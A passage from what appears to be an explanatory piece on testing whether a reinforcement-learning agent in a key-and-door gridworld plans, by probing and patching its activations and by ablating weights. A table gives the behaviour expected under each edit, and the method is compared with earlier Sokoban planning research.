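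Once a probe can read the key's function, the experimenter would edit the activations the probe relies on. The safest way may be to copy in values from a run in an identical room where the demonstration showed the opposite, since this keeps each value within its normal range. The table shows what should happen in rooms where the red key really opens the door and the blue key opens the chest. In the last column, the agent starts with the red key, no keys are on the floor, and the rewards behind the door and in the chest are equal.

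| What the edit changes | Reward behind the door | Reward in the chest | Holding the red key, with two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fetches the red key | Fetches the blue key | Goes to the door |
| The current target, to "blue key" | Fetches the blue key | Fetches the blue key | Goes to the door, or looks for a blue key |
| The positions of the two keys, swapped | Goes to the blue key | Goes to the red key | Goes to the door |
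| Which key opens which lock | Fetches the blue key | Fetches the red key | Goes to the chest |

The first two situations can't distinguish an edit to the keys' function from one that swaps their positions. An agent that needs the red key, but represents it as being where the blue key is, also walks to the blue key. The last situation does distinguish them, because the agent already has a key and only has to choose where to use it. Random edits of the same size would be a necessary control, as they were in Sokoban.

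If the edit had the effects in the bottom row, that would show that the network contains usable information about what each key does. It would not prove that the agent plans, because a long enough conditional rule could use the same information. The experimenter would also have to decode the agent's intended route, as the Sokoban researchers did, and check whether the edit redirects that route through the other key before the agent takes a step. Doing this in a kind of room withheld from training, such as one where the chest contains the key to the door, would help.

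If the key has always worked the same way, the agent probably stores what the key does in its weights, where the Sokoban network stores its information about pushing boxes. The experimenter would look for weights that let a planned route continue through a locked door when the agent has the key, and set them to zero. If the agent is a planner, its decoded route should then stop at a locked door even when it has the key, while routes through open doors should stay the same. The room with randomly open and closed doors would be adequate for this version of the test, provided that the agent trained there forms a route that can be decoded.
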